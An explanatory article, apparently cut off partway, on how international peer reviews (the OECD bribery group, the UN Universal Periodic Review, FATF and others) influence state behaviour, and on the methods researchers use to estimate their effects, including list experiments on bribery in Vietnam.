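# How international peer review changes what states do: evidence from finance, corruption, human rights, governance and nuclear safety

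## What is an international peer review, and how could it change what a state does?

In an international peer review, governments periodically examine another government's laws or conduct against an agreed standard and recommend changes. The recommendations are usually not binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has reviewed its members' economic policies since 1961 and now uses peer review in nearly every field it covers. The United Nations later adopted the method for human rights and corruption, the African Union for governance, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, for its standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. States that operate nuclear power plants also review each other's safety arrangements.

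*Peer Review as a Tool for Co-operation and Change* (Pagani, 2002), a paper written for the OECD, gives the usual definition of peer review as the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a state ...". Pagani described its aim as helping the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. Every peer review, Pagani held, needs a formal basis (such as a treaty clause or a decision by an international organization), a set of standards, designated reviewers and a procedure. Pagani added that the process should be non-adversarial and rest on mutual trust, and that peer pressure is one of its effects.

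Under that definition, a peer review both helps a government and exposes it to blame, and these two functions are in tension. A government has reason to show reviewers its problems if it expects help, but to hide them if it expects blame. Much of the argument over how to design peer reviews is about how much one function interferes with the other.

### One review from start to finish

When a country's anti-corruption laws come up for peer review, the secretariat (the permanent staff of the organization running the review) sends the government a questionnaire, which officials answer by assessing their own laws and practice. This self-assessment can matter even before foreign reviewers get involved, because it brings together departments that may rarely discuss the subject. In *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (Jongen, 2021), delegates described it as a key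 learning moment. Jongen drew on 74 survey responses and 17 interviews with people involved in the OECD Working Group on Bribery, which checks whether states punish companies that bribe foreign officials. She reports what participants think the reviews do and makes no causal claims.

Experts from a few other governments, often two, study the answers and visit the country with secretariat staff. They question ministries, police and prosecutors, and in many reviews companies and civic groups as well. The experts and the secretariat then draft a report, and the reviewed government comments on it, usually more than once.

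The report then goes to the plenary, where delegates from all the member states question the reviewed country's delegation and adopt the text. In the bribery group, everyone except the reviewed state must agree to the text, so the state cannot block criticism of itself. Diplomats call this rule "consensus minus one". Under the UN Convention against Corruption, by contrast, the reviewed state has a say over the final wording. Bao and Hall, in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, trace this to a dispute among the treaty's parties that ended in a compromise in 2009. Some parties opposed site visits, publication and any role for civic groups, while others considered them necessary.

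The report is then published, in whole or in part. Carraro and Jongen (2020), in *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*, found that the UN corruption review automatically publishes only an executive summary, though more than half of the reviewed states had released the full report. In the final stage, the state reports on what it has done, and its peers may question it again. Some regimes, including the UN corruption review, do not check progress systematically. Meanwhile, the reviewed state's own officials review other states, and the OECD notes that today's reviewers will later be reviewed themselves.

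Reviews also differ in the standard they apply. Lehtonen, who sat for nine years on the OECD committee that reviews environmental policy, compares several OECD programmes in *Harder governance built on soft foundations* (2020). The environmental reviews measure a country mainly against its own objectives. The OECD's economic reviewers also question objectives they think are inefficient.

### What peer review is not

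In external monitoring, an international body's own staff or independent experts assess states. The European Union's monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania after they joined in 2007 was external, although people often discuss it alongside peer reviews. Officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gathered the evidence and wrote the reports. Nuclear weapons inspections are also external monitoring because, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, the treaty organization itself inspects states under the Nonproliferation Treaty.

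A peer review produces advice that the state may decline. A court, by contrast, decides whether a state has broken a legal obligation, and its judgment is binding. A ranking, such as an index of perceived corruption, generally ends in a score and can be produced without the state's cooperation or any discussion with it.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Secretariats do much of the drafting in many peer reviews, and FATF gives countries ratings that outsiders can compare almost like ranks. A process is still a peer review if other governments examine the state and take responsibility for the result.

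### Three meanings of success

Suppose a construction company bribes a minister in another country to win a contract, and the company's home state has promised under the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention to punish such bribery.

Implementation means adopting the laws and institutions the promise calls for. For example, parliament makes foreign bribery a crime, allows courts to fine companies as well as individuals, and makes a prosecutor responsible for these cases. Compliance means acting as the standard requires, so prosecutors investigate the construction company, charge it and obtain a penalty. Effectiveness means reducing the underlying problem, which in this case means companies pay fewer bribes abroad.

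These can differ widely. When Jongen wrote, all 44 parties had signed and implemented the convention, but many still had gaps in their laws and 21 had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Scholars call it ceremonial compliance when a state passes the required statute but does not use it. Nobody can say with much confidence whether prosecutions are effective in deterring bribery, because there is no reliable count of bribes.

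A state can also comply fully while the problem gets worse. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Six routes from a report to a reform

A review can change what a state does only if somebody learns something from it, starts to want something new, or fears a loss. Jongen groups the possibilities under transparency, pressure and learning, with transparency mostly a precondition for the other two. A finer division is more useful here, because pressure from a bank works through different people than pressure from a newspaper and fails for different reasons.

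Policy learning happens when officials adopt better methods for aims they already hold. A prosecutor might hear at a plenary how a colleague abroad solved a difficult bribery case, try the technique at home and persuade the ministry to adopt it. Reviewers seldom know a country better than its own authorities do, as a former vice-chair of the OECD's economic review committee conceded in the Australian Treasury's *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, but they can offer experience from elsewhere. Learning doesn't change what a state does when the official who has learned something lacks the staff, money or authority to use it.

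Socialization changes the aims themselves. Delegates to the bribery group spend a week together every three months, and over time their ideas of proper conduct converge. When delegates from a new member state proved uncooperative, others told them that "this is not how we do things here". The delegates then have to persuade colleagues at home, who have never attended a meeting, to accept the norm, and this is probably the step most likely to fail. It is also hard to establish whether the delegates' views changed, because, as Jongen points out, that would require studying the same people over time. Standing networks of national regulators can also work through learning and socialization, even without a formal review or a treaty organization above them.

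In reputational shaming, the review exposes poor performance, other governments or the public think less of the state, and its leaders reform to limit the damage. That damage can be practical, as when a state that ignores foreign requests for evidence finds its own requests unanswered. One delegate told Jongen that an uncooperative country risked looking like "some sort of banana republic". But another had told the government at home about a bad report and found that "it hardly caused a stir". Delegates often feel the pressure personally, but officials in a finance ministry that sends nobody to the meetings may feel none.

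Market enforcement works through banks and investors. When a review body publicly marks a state as deficient, they read the mark as a sign of risk and withdraw or charge more. The firms that lose business complain to the government, which reforms to get the mark removed. The leading candidate for this mechanism is FATF's grey list, its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring that have agreed to fix deficiencies. Ministers might reform out of fear alone, before any bank reacts. But the mechanism works only if investors pay attention to the list and the government cares about losing them.

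Under conditionality, a government or organization withholds a benefit, such as membership or funds, until the state makes specified reforms. The review supplies the evidence for deciding whether to withhold it. An identifiable body makes that decision, unlike in market enforcement, where many firms make separate commercial choices. The threat works only if it is credible, and it weakens once the state has the benefit.

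Domestic empowerment can work without foreign punishment. A justice minister who wants an independent prosecutor can cite the report in cabinet, or an opposition party can read it out in parliament, and so begin to win an argument they had been losing. The OECD itself says that recommendations can help governments win support at home for difficult measures. *Can economic surveillance make a difference?*, a study of OECD economic reviews, also found them useful for building support for reform, especially in countries facing an economic crisis. This route works only if there are reformers who are able to use the report.

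One case can involve several routes. Jongen credits Britain's Bribery Act partly to the bribery group's threat to blacklist British companies, which could have damaged reputations and cost money. Jongen also cites a bribery scandal as a cause, and scandals bring domestic criticism.

The regimes differ a good deal in which of these routes they allow. The African Peer Review Mechanism, listed in the table, is a voluntary review of governance among African Union members.

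| Regime | Who reviews | What is published | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD economic reviews | OECD staff draft; delegates of member states question and approve | Full report | Questions at the next review |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Experts from two states, then all members | Full report | Repeat evaluation, missions to ministers, critical press statements |
| UN Universal Periodic Review (human rights) | Any UN member state may make recommendations | Recommendations and the state's response | Questions at the next review, some years later |
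| FATF | Trained experts from its network, then the plenary | Full report with ratings | Closer follow-up and possibly the grey list |
| EU monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania (external monitoring) | European Commission staff | Commission reports | More reports; some governments tied entry to the passport-free Schengen area to progress |
| African Peer Review Mechanism | A panel of eminent Africans and experts, then heads of state | Country report and a national action plan | Progress reports, with no formal penalty |
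| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other parties to the treaty | Summary of the meeting; each state decides on its own report | Questions at the next meeting |

### Why states comply at all

The six routes draw on older theories about why states keep international commitments. Enforcement theory holds that states weigh gains and losses, and comply when breaking the rules would leave them worse off. Shaming, market enforcement and conditionality all fit this theory. Constructivists hold that states comply when they accept a norm as legitimate and come to see following it as proper, which is how socialization works. Domestic empowerment fits less neatly because it works by changing which groups prevail in a state's internal politics.

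The management theory, which owes most to Chayes and Chayes, starts from the claim that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests. Officials then follow the rules by default, because weighing the pros and cons every time would take a lot of effort, and they also feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a general propensity to comply is a working assumption that statistics could not prove, and they say the same of the opposite view, that states comply only when it serves their interests.

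Chayes and Chayes explain states' failure to meet treaty obligations by pointing to ambiguous treaty language, lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. For example, a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent depends on power stations and drivers to change what they do, and it needs legislation, detailed regulations, scientific judgment and money before emissions fall. If that is the typical case, punishing the state achieves little, and a good review works through policy learning by clarifying the obligation, finding the bottleneck and offering help.

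Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but rejected the management school's interpretation of it. They imagined a school board member who has cut rehearsals and wants to know whether the orchestras have suffered. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to join, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties required little.

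The depth of an agreement is therefore what matters. Downs and colleagues measure depth by how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each is tempted to cheat, and each keeps to the bargain only because the other would retaliate by raising its own tariffs. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but its general lesson is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

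The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is only suggestive. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. When governments lowered trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also made it harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation. But the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, though Downs and colleagues doubt that a collapsing Soviet Union is a fair test. They also admit that even if compliance figures are misleading, this does not prove that enforcement matters.

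Their warning about inference still holds, and it applies especially to peer review. The reviewed government comments on the draft and in some regimes approves the final wording. The governments reviewing it know that they will be reviewed too. Everyone involved therefore has some reason to settle on recommendations that the state already planned to carry out, and a state that carries out nearly all of them may have been asked for very little.

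## How can the effect of a review be told apart from reform that was coming anyway?

UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014), a study of the UN's Universal Periodic Review, found that governments had acted on 48 percent of the recommendations it assessed within two and a half years of receiving them. The Universal Rights Group, in *The UPR Mechanism*, concluded from this study that the review has "a strong impact on the ground". But the percentage alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show what the same governments would have done without a review, which researchers call the counterfactual.

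In an invented example, a government receives 100 recommendations and carries out 60. It would have carried out 45 of those anyway, because its ministries had already planned them, so the review's effect is 15. A second government carries out only 30 of its 100 recommendations, but would have carried out just 5 without the review. The effect there is 25, even though the implementation rate is half as high. In real cases, researchers can count the recommendations a government carried out, but can only estimate how many of those it would have carried out without the review.

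### Why implementation rates run high

Reviewers often recommend what a state is already doing. McMahon, in *Framing the Picture*, sorted almost 80,000 recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) by their main verb, and found that 16 percent asked the state to continue or maintain existing efforts. A government can satisfy these without changing anything. UPR Info found that governments had acted on 64 percent of such recommendations, compared with 35 percent of those that asked for a specific step, such as commuting death sentences.

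States also accept easy recommendations more often. According to McMahon, they accepted 88 percent of the recommendations that asked them to continue what they were doing, make general efforts or seek outside help, but only 55 percent of those that asked them to consider a change or take a specific action. Governments then acted on 55 percent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 percent of those they had "noted", which in diplomatic usage means declined. Accepting a recommendation may commit a government to it, but the same gap would appear if governments simply accepted what they already intended to do.

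Results can also depend on who reports them, and in many regimes the state reports on itself. UPR Info also asked civic groups, national human rights institutions and UN agencies, and received comments on 11,527 of 20,452 recommendations. Most of the submissions came from civic groups, which tend to be critical, so UPR Info suggests that its figure of 48 percent may be too low. But its scoring tends to raise the figure. It averaged the answers, with 0 for no implementation and 1 for full implementation, and counted anything from 0.33 upwards as at least partial. If a government reported that it had done everything and a civic group replied that it had done nothing, the average was 0.5 and the recommendation counted as at least partially implemented.

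Several bodies may also review the same law. Jongen notes that this is normal for anti-corruption legislation, which makes it hard to tell which body's review was decisive, if any single one was. Timing can help a little. UPR Info's success stories include Sierra Leone's ratification of two child labour conventions in the month after its May 2011 review. A month is very little time to prepare a ratification, so the government had probably started before the review.

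### When willing states volunteer

Selection effects arise when the states that join or invite a review differ from those that do not. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing them afterwards with the healthy shows very little about the drug's effect.

Von Stein's own case was the commitment under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty not to restrict payments for international transactions. An earlier analysis had found that states that made the commitment were up to 27 percent less likely to impose restrictions. But among states that eventually signed, the big change came before signature, when the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly four years. The Fund usually urged members to sign once they had removed their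 restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical method that allows for causes that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the legal obligation had little constraining power of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their commitments, so evidence of the first does not refute the second. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they matched signatories with similar states that had not signed, they found an effect close to the earlier estimate. But researchers can match states only on what they have measured, and political will is hard to measure. The two sides had much the same data but reached different answers because they made different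 assumptions about what they could not observe.

Selection can also make a review look useless or even harmful. Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli (2025), in *Conflict-related sexual violence and the Universal Periodic Review of the United Nations*, found that every state whose forces were committing such violence at the time of its review received recommendations about it. A simple comparison of states would therefore link recommendations with more violence, even if the recommendations did not cause it.

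### Comparing one change with another

Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate the counterfactual. It compares the change in reviewed countries with the change over the same period in countries that had no review. Suppose ten countries undergo a bribery review and ten others do not. These invented figures give the average number of bribery investigations per country:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
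|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed countries | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Countries without a review | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 3 |

The reviewed countries gained 8 investigations, but something other than the review, perhaps a well-publicized scandal, raised the number everywhere. Comparing the two groups only in the later year gives a difference of 5, but the reviewed countries already had 2 more investigations in the earlier year. Subtracting the unreviewed countries' gain of 5 from the reviewed countries' gain of 8 removes both the shared rise and the initial gap, leaving an estimated effect of 3.

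This estimate is correct only if the reviewed countries would also have gained 5 investigations without the review, rising from 10 to 15. Under this parallel-trends assumption, the groups may start at different levels, but without the review they must change by the same amount. If the ten countries had invited reviewers because reforming ministers had just taken office, they might have gained all 8 anyway, in which case the true effect would be zero.

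Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. The states in von Stein's data would fail this check, because their restrictions were already falling fast before they signed. Passing it is some evidence that the review had an effect, but not proof, because a new government can take office in the same year the reviewers arrive.

Reviews can also affect the comparison group. In a rotating scheme, a country without a review this year may have had one last year or may be preparing for the next. If it reforms for that reason, part of the gain of 5 in the table is an effect of reviewing, and the estimate of 3 is too low. Dietrich and colleagues tried to address this problem by matching states with similar histories of recommendations. Their estimates still differed in direction depending on whether they measured sexual violence from the reports of Amnesty International,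 Human Rights Watch or the US State Department.

### What a lottery can settle

In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule determines which states are reviewed and when, so a state's willingness does not affect either. For example, in September 2007 the UN Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order in which states would undergo the Universal Periodic Review. A related method, regression discontinuity, compares outcomes just before and just after a cut-off, such as the date FATF lists a country.

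Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used the lottery to compare states in their review years with states in other years between 2008 and 2020. A review raised the probability that a state would begin prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses from 13.5 to 18.2 percent. Amnesties for political opponents rose from 2.4 to 4.4 percent of country-years, while truth commissions, which can uncover new evidence against a government, fell from 1.55 to 0.21 percent. Schmidt found no change in torture, political killings or general respect for human rights.

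Schmidt then repeated the analysis as if each review had happened one, two or three years earlier or later. The effects disappeared, which makes it less likely that they reflect a longer trend. Schmidt also simulated 10,000 lotteries to see how often chance alone would produce results like these. The real lottery had some exceptions, the largest being that 56 current or incoming council members had to be reviewed in the last year of their terms. When Schmidt kept those 56 dates fixed in the simulations, the finding on amnesties held up, but the findings on trials and truth commissions became less secure. The truth commission finding also rests on very few events, with only one commission in all the review years.

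This is much better evidence than an implementation rate, but it answers a narrower question. The lottery decided when each state would be reviewed, and every state knew its turn would come. If the prospect of review makes governments behave slightly better every year, Schmidt's comparison would not detect that effect. The design also depends on states attending their reviews. Israel missed its date in January 2013 but appeared that October, so its review year did not change. The United States opted out of its 2025 review, as Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) reports, and later studies will have to account for that gap.

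### Following one case and asking the participants

Process tracing means reconstructing a single reform step by step from drafts, minutes, dates and interviews. For a new bribery law, a researcher would ask whether a bill existed before the reviewers arrived, who changed it afterwards, and whether officials cited the report when they argued for the change. This can show how a review affected a reform, which a statistical comparison usually can't.

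It can also fail to rule out rival explanations. When Israel appeared for its postponed review, its delegation announced that the government would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Schmidt treats this as the most direct evidence that a review led to a reform, since the announcement came at the review itself and after months of diplomatic pressure. But Israel described the release as a confidence-building measure towards an agreement with the Palestinians, and the United States had helped broker an earlier release. The government may have agreed to the release because of the negotiations and timed the announcement to coincide with the review. Researchers also tend to trace cases in which a reform happened, and these can't show how often reviews change nothing.

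Surveys and interviews reach people who saw the process from inside. In Jongen's survey of the OECD Working Group on Bribery, about 90 percent of the delegates who answered the question agreed that they felt under pressure to act on its recommendations. This is good evidence that the delegates felt pressure but weak evidence that their governments acted on it, since many members of the group had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Only 74 of the 192 people Jongen contacted took part, and participants may have reasons to believe that their own meetings are worthwhile. They are also no better placed than others to know what their governments would have done without the review. For conduct that people hide, researchers can use a list experiment, a survey method that has let them estimate bribery without asking any manager to confess.

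### The marks each route should leave

Even a sound estimate of a review's effect doesn't show how the review produced it. If a review caused 15 reforms, officials may have learned something from it, or ministers may have feared for their reputation. Each mechanism should leave different evidence, although some of it overlaps.

| Route | What should be visible if it is at work | What can look the same |
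|---|---|---|
| Policy learning | Officials copy particular methods from their peers, mainly where they already wanted the result and have the staff to pursue it | Socialization |
| Socialization | Delegates' own speech changes after they take part, and the change in conduct lasts without an audience | Policy learning |
| Reputational shaming | Effects grow with publicity and with the importance of the critic | Conditionality, market enforcement, domestic empowerment |
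| Market enforcement | Money moves or borrowing costs rise when the review body publishes its findings | Shaming, if ministers act before investors do |
| Conditionality | Reforms match the stated conditions, come shortly before the decision on the benefit, and slow down once the state has it | Shaming by a powerful state |
| Domestic empowerment | Reformers use the report, and effects appear only where they hold some power | Shaming in front of the state's own public |

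Policy learning and socialization both predict changes that outlast the meeting. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what officials wanted beforehand, which can't be learned from a single survey like Jongen's. Socialization is also easy to confuse with adaptation, in which officials change their behavior only temporarily. Ma and Schmidt (2026), in *Adaptation to International Organizations*, use timing to distinguish the two in diplomats' speeches. Socialization should change what diplomats say after a review, while adaptation should appear as the review approaches and then fade.

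When a government responds to criticism from a major ally, it is hard to tell whether shaming caused the response. The government may value the ally's good opinion, or it may listen because the ally pays for its army. The second reason is closer to conditionality, even if nobody has stated a condition. Criticism from a respected state that provides no aid or protection would be a better test of shaming.

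Market enforcement is also ambiguous, because a government that fears losing money may reform before any bank reacts, and the financial data may then show nothing. The absence of a market reaction is therefore evidence that actual losses didn't prompt the reform, but fear of losses still could have. It would help to know whether governments that depend more on foreign banks respond more strongly to the same publicity.

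Schmidt found that reviews increase internet searches about human rights in the reviewed country. This fits both shaming and domestic empowerment, since the publicity could embarrass leaders or help their opponents. Comparing countries by how much power their courts have over the executive is more informative. The effect on amnesties was largest where judges constrained leaders least, which suggests that leaders there could use amnesties as a quick gesture to impress foreign critics. But prosecutions of officials also increased where courts were strongest, as domestic empowerment would predict. The same review may therefore lead to different reforms in different ways.

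## What have OECD peer reviews changed?

The OECD Working Group on Bribery is a good test of whether peer review can change what states do without formal sanctions. Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, has called its monitoring the "gold standard". The group checks whether states actually prosecute companies, which neither the Council of Europe's corruption review nor the UN's does. Jongen therefore treats it as a most-likely case, because if this review struggles to change what states do, others probably struggle more. Researchers have also estimated its effect on bribery itself, whereas most studies of peer review look only at laws and policies.

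### How the bribery group applies pressure

Every party to the Anti-Bribery Convention must undergo review, in phases that become more demanding. In Phase 1, the group checks on paper whether a country's laws meet the convention's requirements. In Phase 2, examiners visit for about a week to see how the authorities apply those laws. Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrates on enforcement, including whether prosecutors investigate suspected bribery and courts punish offenders. Phase 4, which began in 2016, also examines problems specific to each country. The group is now designing a fifth phase.

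The reviewed state cannot block its own report, so the group can follow criticism with further steps. It can make a country repeat an evaluation more than once. One delegate told Jongen that a repeat would be "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us", since it takes officials in several ministries away from their normal work. If that doesn't help, the chair can write to the responsible minister, or the group can send a high-level mission to meet ministers. Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Russia and Sweden have received such missions.

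The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) describes how this worked at the group's March 2025 meeting. The group agreed to send letters to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, and judged Poland's action plan insufficient. Denmark apologized for submitting two reports late, and the group invited the Danish ambassador to its next meeting. Delegates also heard the results of missions to Peru and Slovenia. None of these steps directly costs a country money.

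### Where the pressure stops

In Jongen's survey of participants, 76.1 percent said that the group exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely. Just under 70 percent said the same about mutual learning, but only 51.4 percent did about public pressure.

But the pressure falls mainly on the delegates who attend the meetings, about half of whom come from justice ministries, prosecution services and similar offices. One delegate contrasted the justice ministry, whose officials had to sit through the meetings, with the national association of accountants, which had perhaps heard of the review once. Delegates don't want to return to Paris with nothing to report, but they often can't make other departments act.

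The interviews also provide evidence on the management theory, which attributes failures to comply to unclear obligations and lack of capacity. None of the delegates Jongen interviewed found their obligations unclear. Many complained of too few investigators and too little money, but governments decide how many investigators to fund, and several delegates said that foreign bribery had become a lower priority for their government. A government also puts its exporters at a disadvantage if it prosecutes them while other governments do not prosecute theirs. Jongen concluded that states fail to comply mostly because the disadvantages of compliance outweigh the benefits for them, and that learning becomes useful once a government is willing to act.

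### Counting bribes that nobody will admit to

Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention increased when Phase 3 of its peer reviews began. *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) counts 259 foreign bribery cases enforced by the convention's parties in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014. This comparison can't show that the reviews caused the increase, and more cases do not necessarily mean fewer bribes.

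Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, measured bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam. They used an annual business survey that included 5,689 foreign firms that had entered the country after 2005. About 59 percent of foreign investors there came from states that had signed the convention, and they dealt with the same officials under the same rules as investors from other states.

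A review that makes bribery riskier also makes managers less willing to admit to it. When the survey asked about bribes directly, the share of firms from signatory states that declined to answer rose from about 26 to 33 percent after Phase 3 began. A researcher relying on those answers could have mistaken a refusal to answer for a sign that the firm didn't pay bribes.

Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher randomly divides 1,000 firms into two equal groups. Managers in the first group see a list of three harmless activities and report only how many of them their firm has done. Their average is 1.6. Managers in the second group see the same list plus paying a bribe. They also report only a total, so a manager who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the firm paid a bribe. Their average is 1.8. Because the groups are random, the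 harmless activities should account for about 1.6 in both. The extra 0.2 must come from the bribe, so about 20 percent of firms paid one.

In the real survey, the harmless items were following the procedures on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for a domestic partner that had already registered. The sensitive item was an informal payment to speed up registration. The averages were 1.629 without the sensitive item and 1.882 with it, which means that about 25 percent of firms had paid.

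The next step was to compare firms that registered before 2010 with firms that registered later. Jensen and Malesky chose 2010 as the dividing line for all signatories, including those whose own review came years later, because the OECD had by then announced the schedule and companies knew that scrutiny was coming. These are the shares of firms that paid bribes:

| Home country of the firm | Registered before Phase 3 | Registered after Phase 3 began |
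|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the convention | 30% | About 22% |
| Non-signatory | 21% | Almost 27% |

After adjusting for survey year, industry and firm characteristics, Jensen and Malesky found that bribery by signatory firms fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to bribery by other firms. Most of this difference comes from an adjusted rise of 14.4 points among the other firms, while the signatory firms' own rate fell by only about 5 points. The 19.3-point estimate relies on the parallel-trends assumption that bribery would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. This is plausible because Vietnam had recently joined the World Trade Organization and many observers thought that corruption was growing along with the opportunities for profit.

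Jensen and Malesky then divided signatory states by whether they had investigated or punished at least one foreign briber in the previous year. Bribery by firms from the enforcing states fell by about 8 points, or by 22.5 points relative to firms from non-signatory states. Firms from non-enforcing states bribed about as often as before. Jensen and Malesky infer that a firm's fear for its reputation can stop bribery from growing, but that only the threat of punishment reduces it.

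The estimates support that distinction only weakly. The relative fall was 22.5 points for firms from enforcing states and 13.9 points for those from non-enforcing states, each with a standard error of nine or ten points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study's best comparison may be a narrower one between firms from Japan and South Korea, which have signed the convention, and firms from Taiwan and Singapore, which have not. All four economies are rich and export a great deal. Taiwan also helps with the selection problem, because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organizations whether or not it wants to fight bribery. Bribery by the Japanese and South Korean firms fell by 21 points relative to the others, although their governments hardly enforced the convention. Jensen and Malesky attribute this to firms' concern for their reputation, since Phase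 3 reports describe individual cases in detail and a company that appears in one may lose partners or licences. But the United States has often punished companies based in other countries, so fear of American prosecution may have influenced these firms more than concern for their reputation.

### Do bribes fall, or do other firms pay them?

Jensen and Malesky had not predicted the rise among non-signatory firms. In *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) suggested that it was regulatory leakage, which occurs when rules reduce a type of conduct among those they cover but increase it among those they do not.

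For example, suppose five firms compete on equal terms for a licence worth $1 million, so each can expect $200,000 on average. A firm that had to spend $300,000 on bribes to stay in the running would lose money on average. If the convention leads three firms to withdraw, the other two can each expect $500,000, and the same bribes become worth paying. In Chapman and colleagues' model, the firms that respond this way are mostly the less productive ones, which would struggle to win fairly.

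In the model, firms covered by the convention may also shift to paying bribes through intermediaries. Chapman and colleagues found evidence of this in Vietnam, where firms from enforcing states were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. The list experiment treated hiring a local law or consulting firm as harmless, so a company that let its consultant pay officials instead of paying them itself would have looked like one that had stopped bribing. Jensen and Malesky acknowledge that they measured only direct payments.

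Leakage would also make the estimate of 19.3 points exaggerate how much signatory firms improved, because Phase 3 itself would have caused some of the non-signatory firms' extra bribery. If Phase 3 caused all of that increase, it lowered the signatory firms' bribery rate by only about 5 points, which is how much their own rate fell.

Crippa and colleagues tested the idea worldwide, starting with 1,445 known cases of actual or alleged cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They kept only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, because a country that prosecutes its own companies energetically would otherwise appear more corrupt. They then compared countries that had entered Phase 3 with countries that had not.

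Six years after entering Phase 3, a country had about one fewer bribery case a year than expected from the trend in the other countries. The average before Phase 3 was 0.74 cases a year. The difference can exceed that average only because it is measured against the other countries, whose firms may have bribed more over the same period. Crippa and colleagues found no similar effect after Phase 2, which suggests that scrutiny of enforcement matters more than scrutiny of laws.

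To separate compliance from leakage, Crippa and colleagues compared foreign markets by how much the two groups of firms competed in them. Leakage should be small where the groups competed little, and Phase 3 still reduced bribery by the covered firms there. The gap between the groups grew almost three times as much where they competed most. Crippa and colleagues attribute the extra growth to leakage and calculate that, in these markets, cases involving the other firms rose by nearly twice as many as cases involving the covered firms fell.

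This would mean that the convention increased the total number of bribes in the most competitive markets. But the calculation assumes that covered firms cut their bribery equally everywhere. If they cut it more where competition was strong, perhaps because rivals there were more likely to report them, the leakage was smaller. Any study of known cases will also miss firms that have learned to hide their bribes better.

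The obvious remedy is to bring more countries under similar rules. Chinese firms were among those whose bribery in Vietnam increased after 2010. In August 2026, China's legislature released a draft law that would cover bribes that Chinese companies pay abroad (Morrison Foerster, *China's Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law*, 2026). Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to join the convention in 2025.

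### Peer pressure and scandal in Britain

The UK Bribery Act of 2010 is probably the best-known reform credited to the group. In 2006, British prosecutors dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the government invoked national security. The group kept pressing Britain to reform its bribery laws and threatened to blacklist British companies. Parliament then replaced the old laws with the Act.

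Jongen credits both the threat and the scandal for the act, while Jensen and Malesky say Britain's commitments under the convention strongly motivated it. It is hard to know whether the scandal alone would have been enough to produce the act. German prosecutions also increased after a scandal at the electronics company Siemens, but the group was also pressing Germany.

Most likely, the scandal and the review made each other more effective. Reviewers had already identified the gaps in the law, so a remedy was available when the scandal created demand for one. One delegate told Jongen that all they had to do was "hope for a large foreign bribery scandal". If so, the review influenced the reform's content and perhaps its timing, but it needed an outside event to get ministers' attention.

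The act may have affected companies' behavior. Among British firms in Vietnam, the share paying bribes at registration fell from 45 percent before 2010 to 24 percent afterwards, though this comparison has no control group. The group had less success with the central issue in the BAE affair. Article 5 of the convention bars national economic interest and relations with another state from influencing a bribery investigation. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023) shows that the group was still concerned about Britain's lack of progress on Article 5 thirteen years after the act.

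### The gentler reviews of aid and environmental policy

Other OECD reviews rely much less on pressure. The Development Assistance Committee, a group of countries that give foreign aid, has reviewed its members since 1962. Two member states examine each donor's aid ministry and usually visit a country that receives the donor's aid. The donor can question the report and ask for changes before publication. Since the 1990s, each donor has had a review only once every four to six years.

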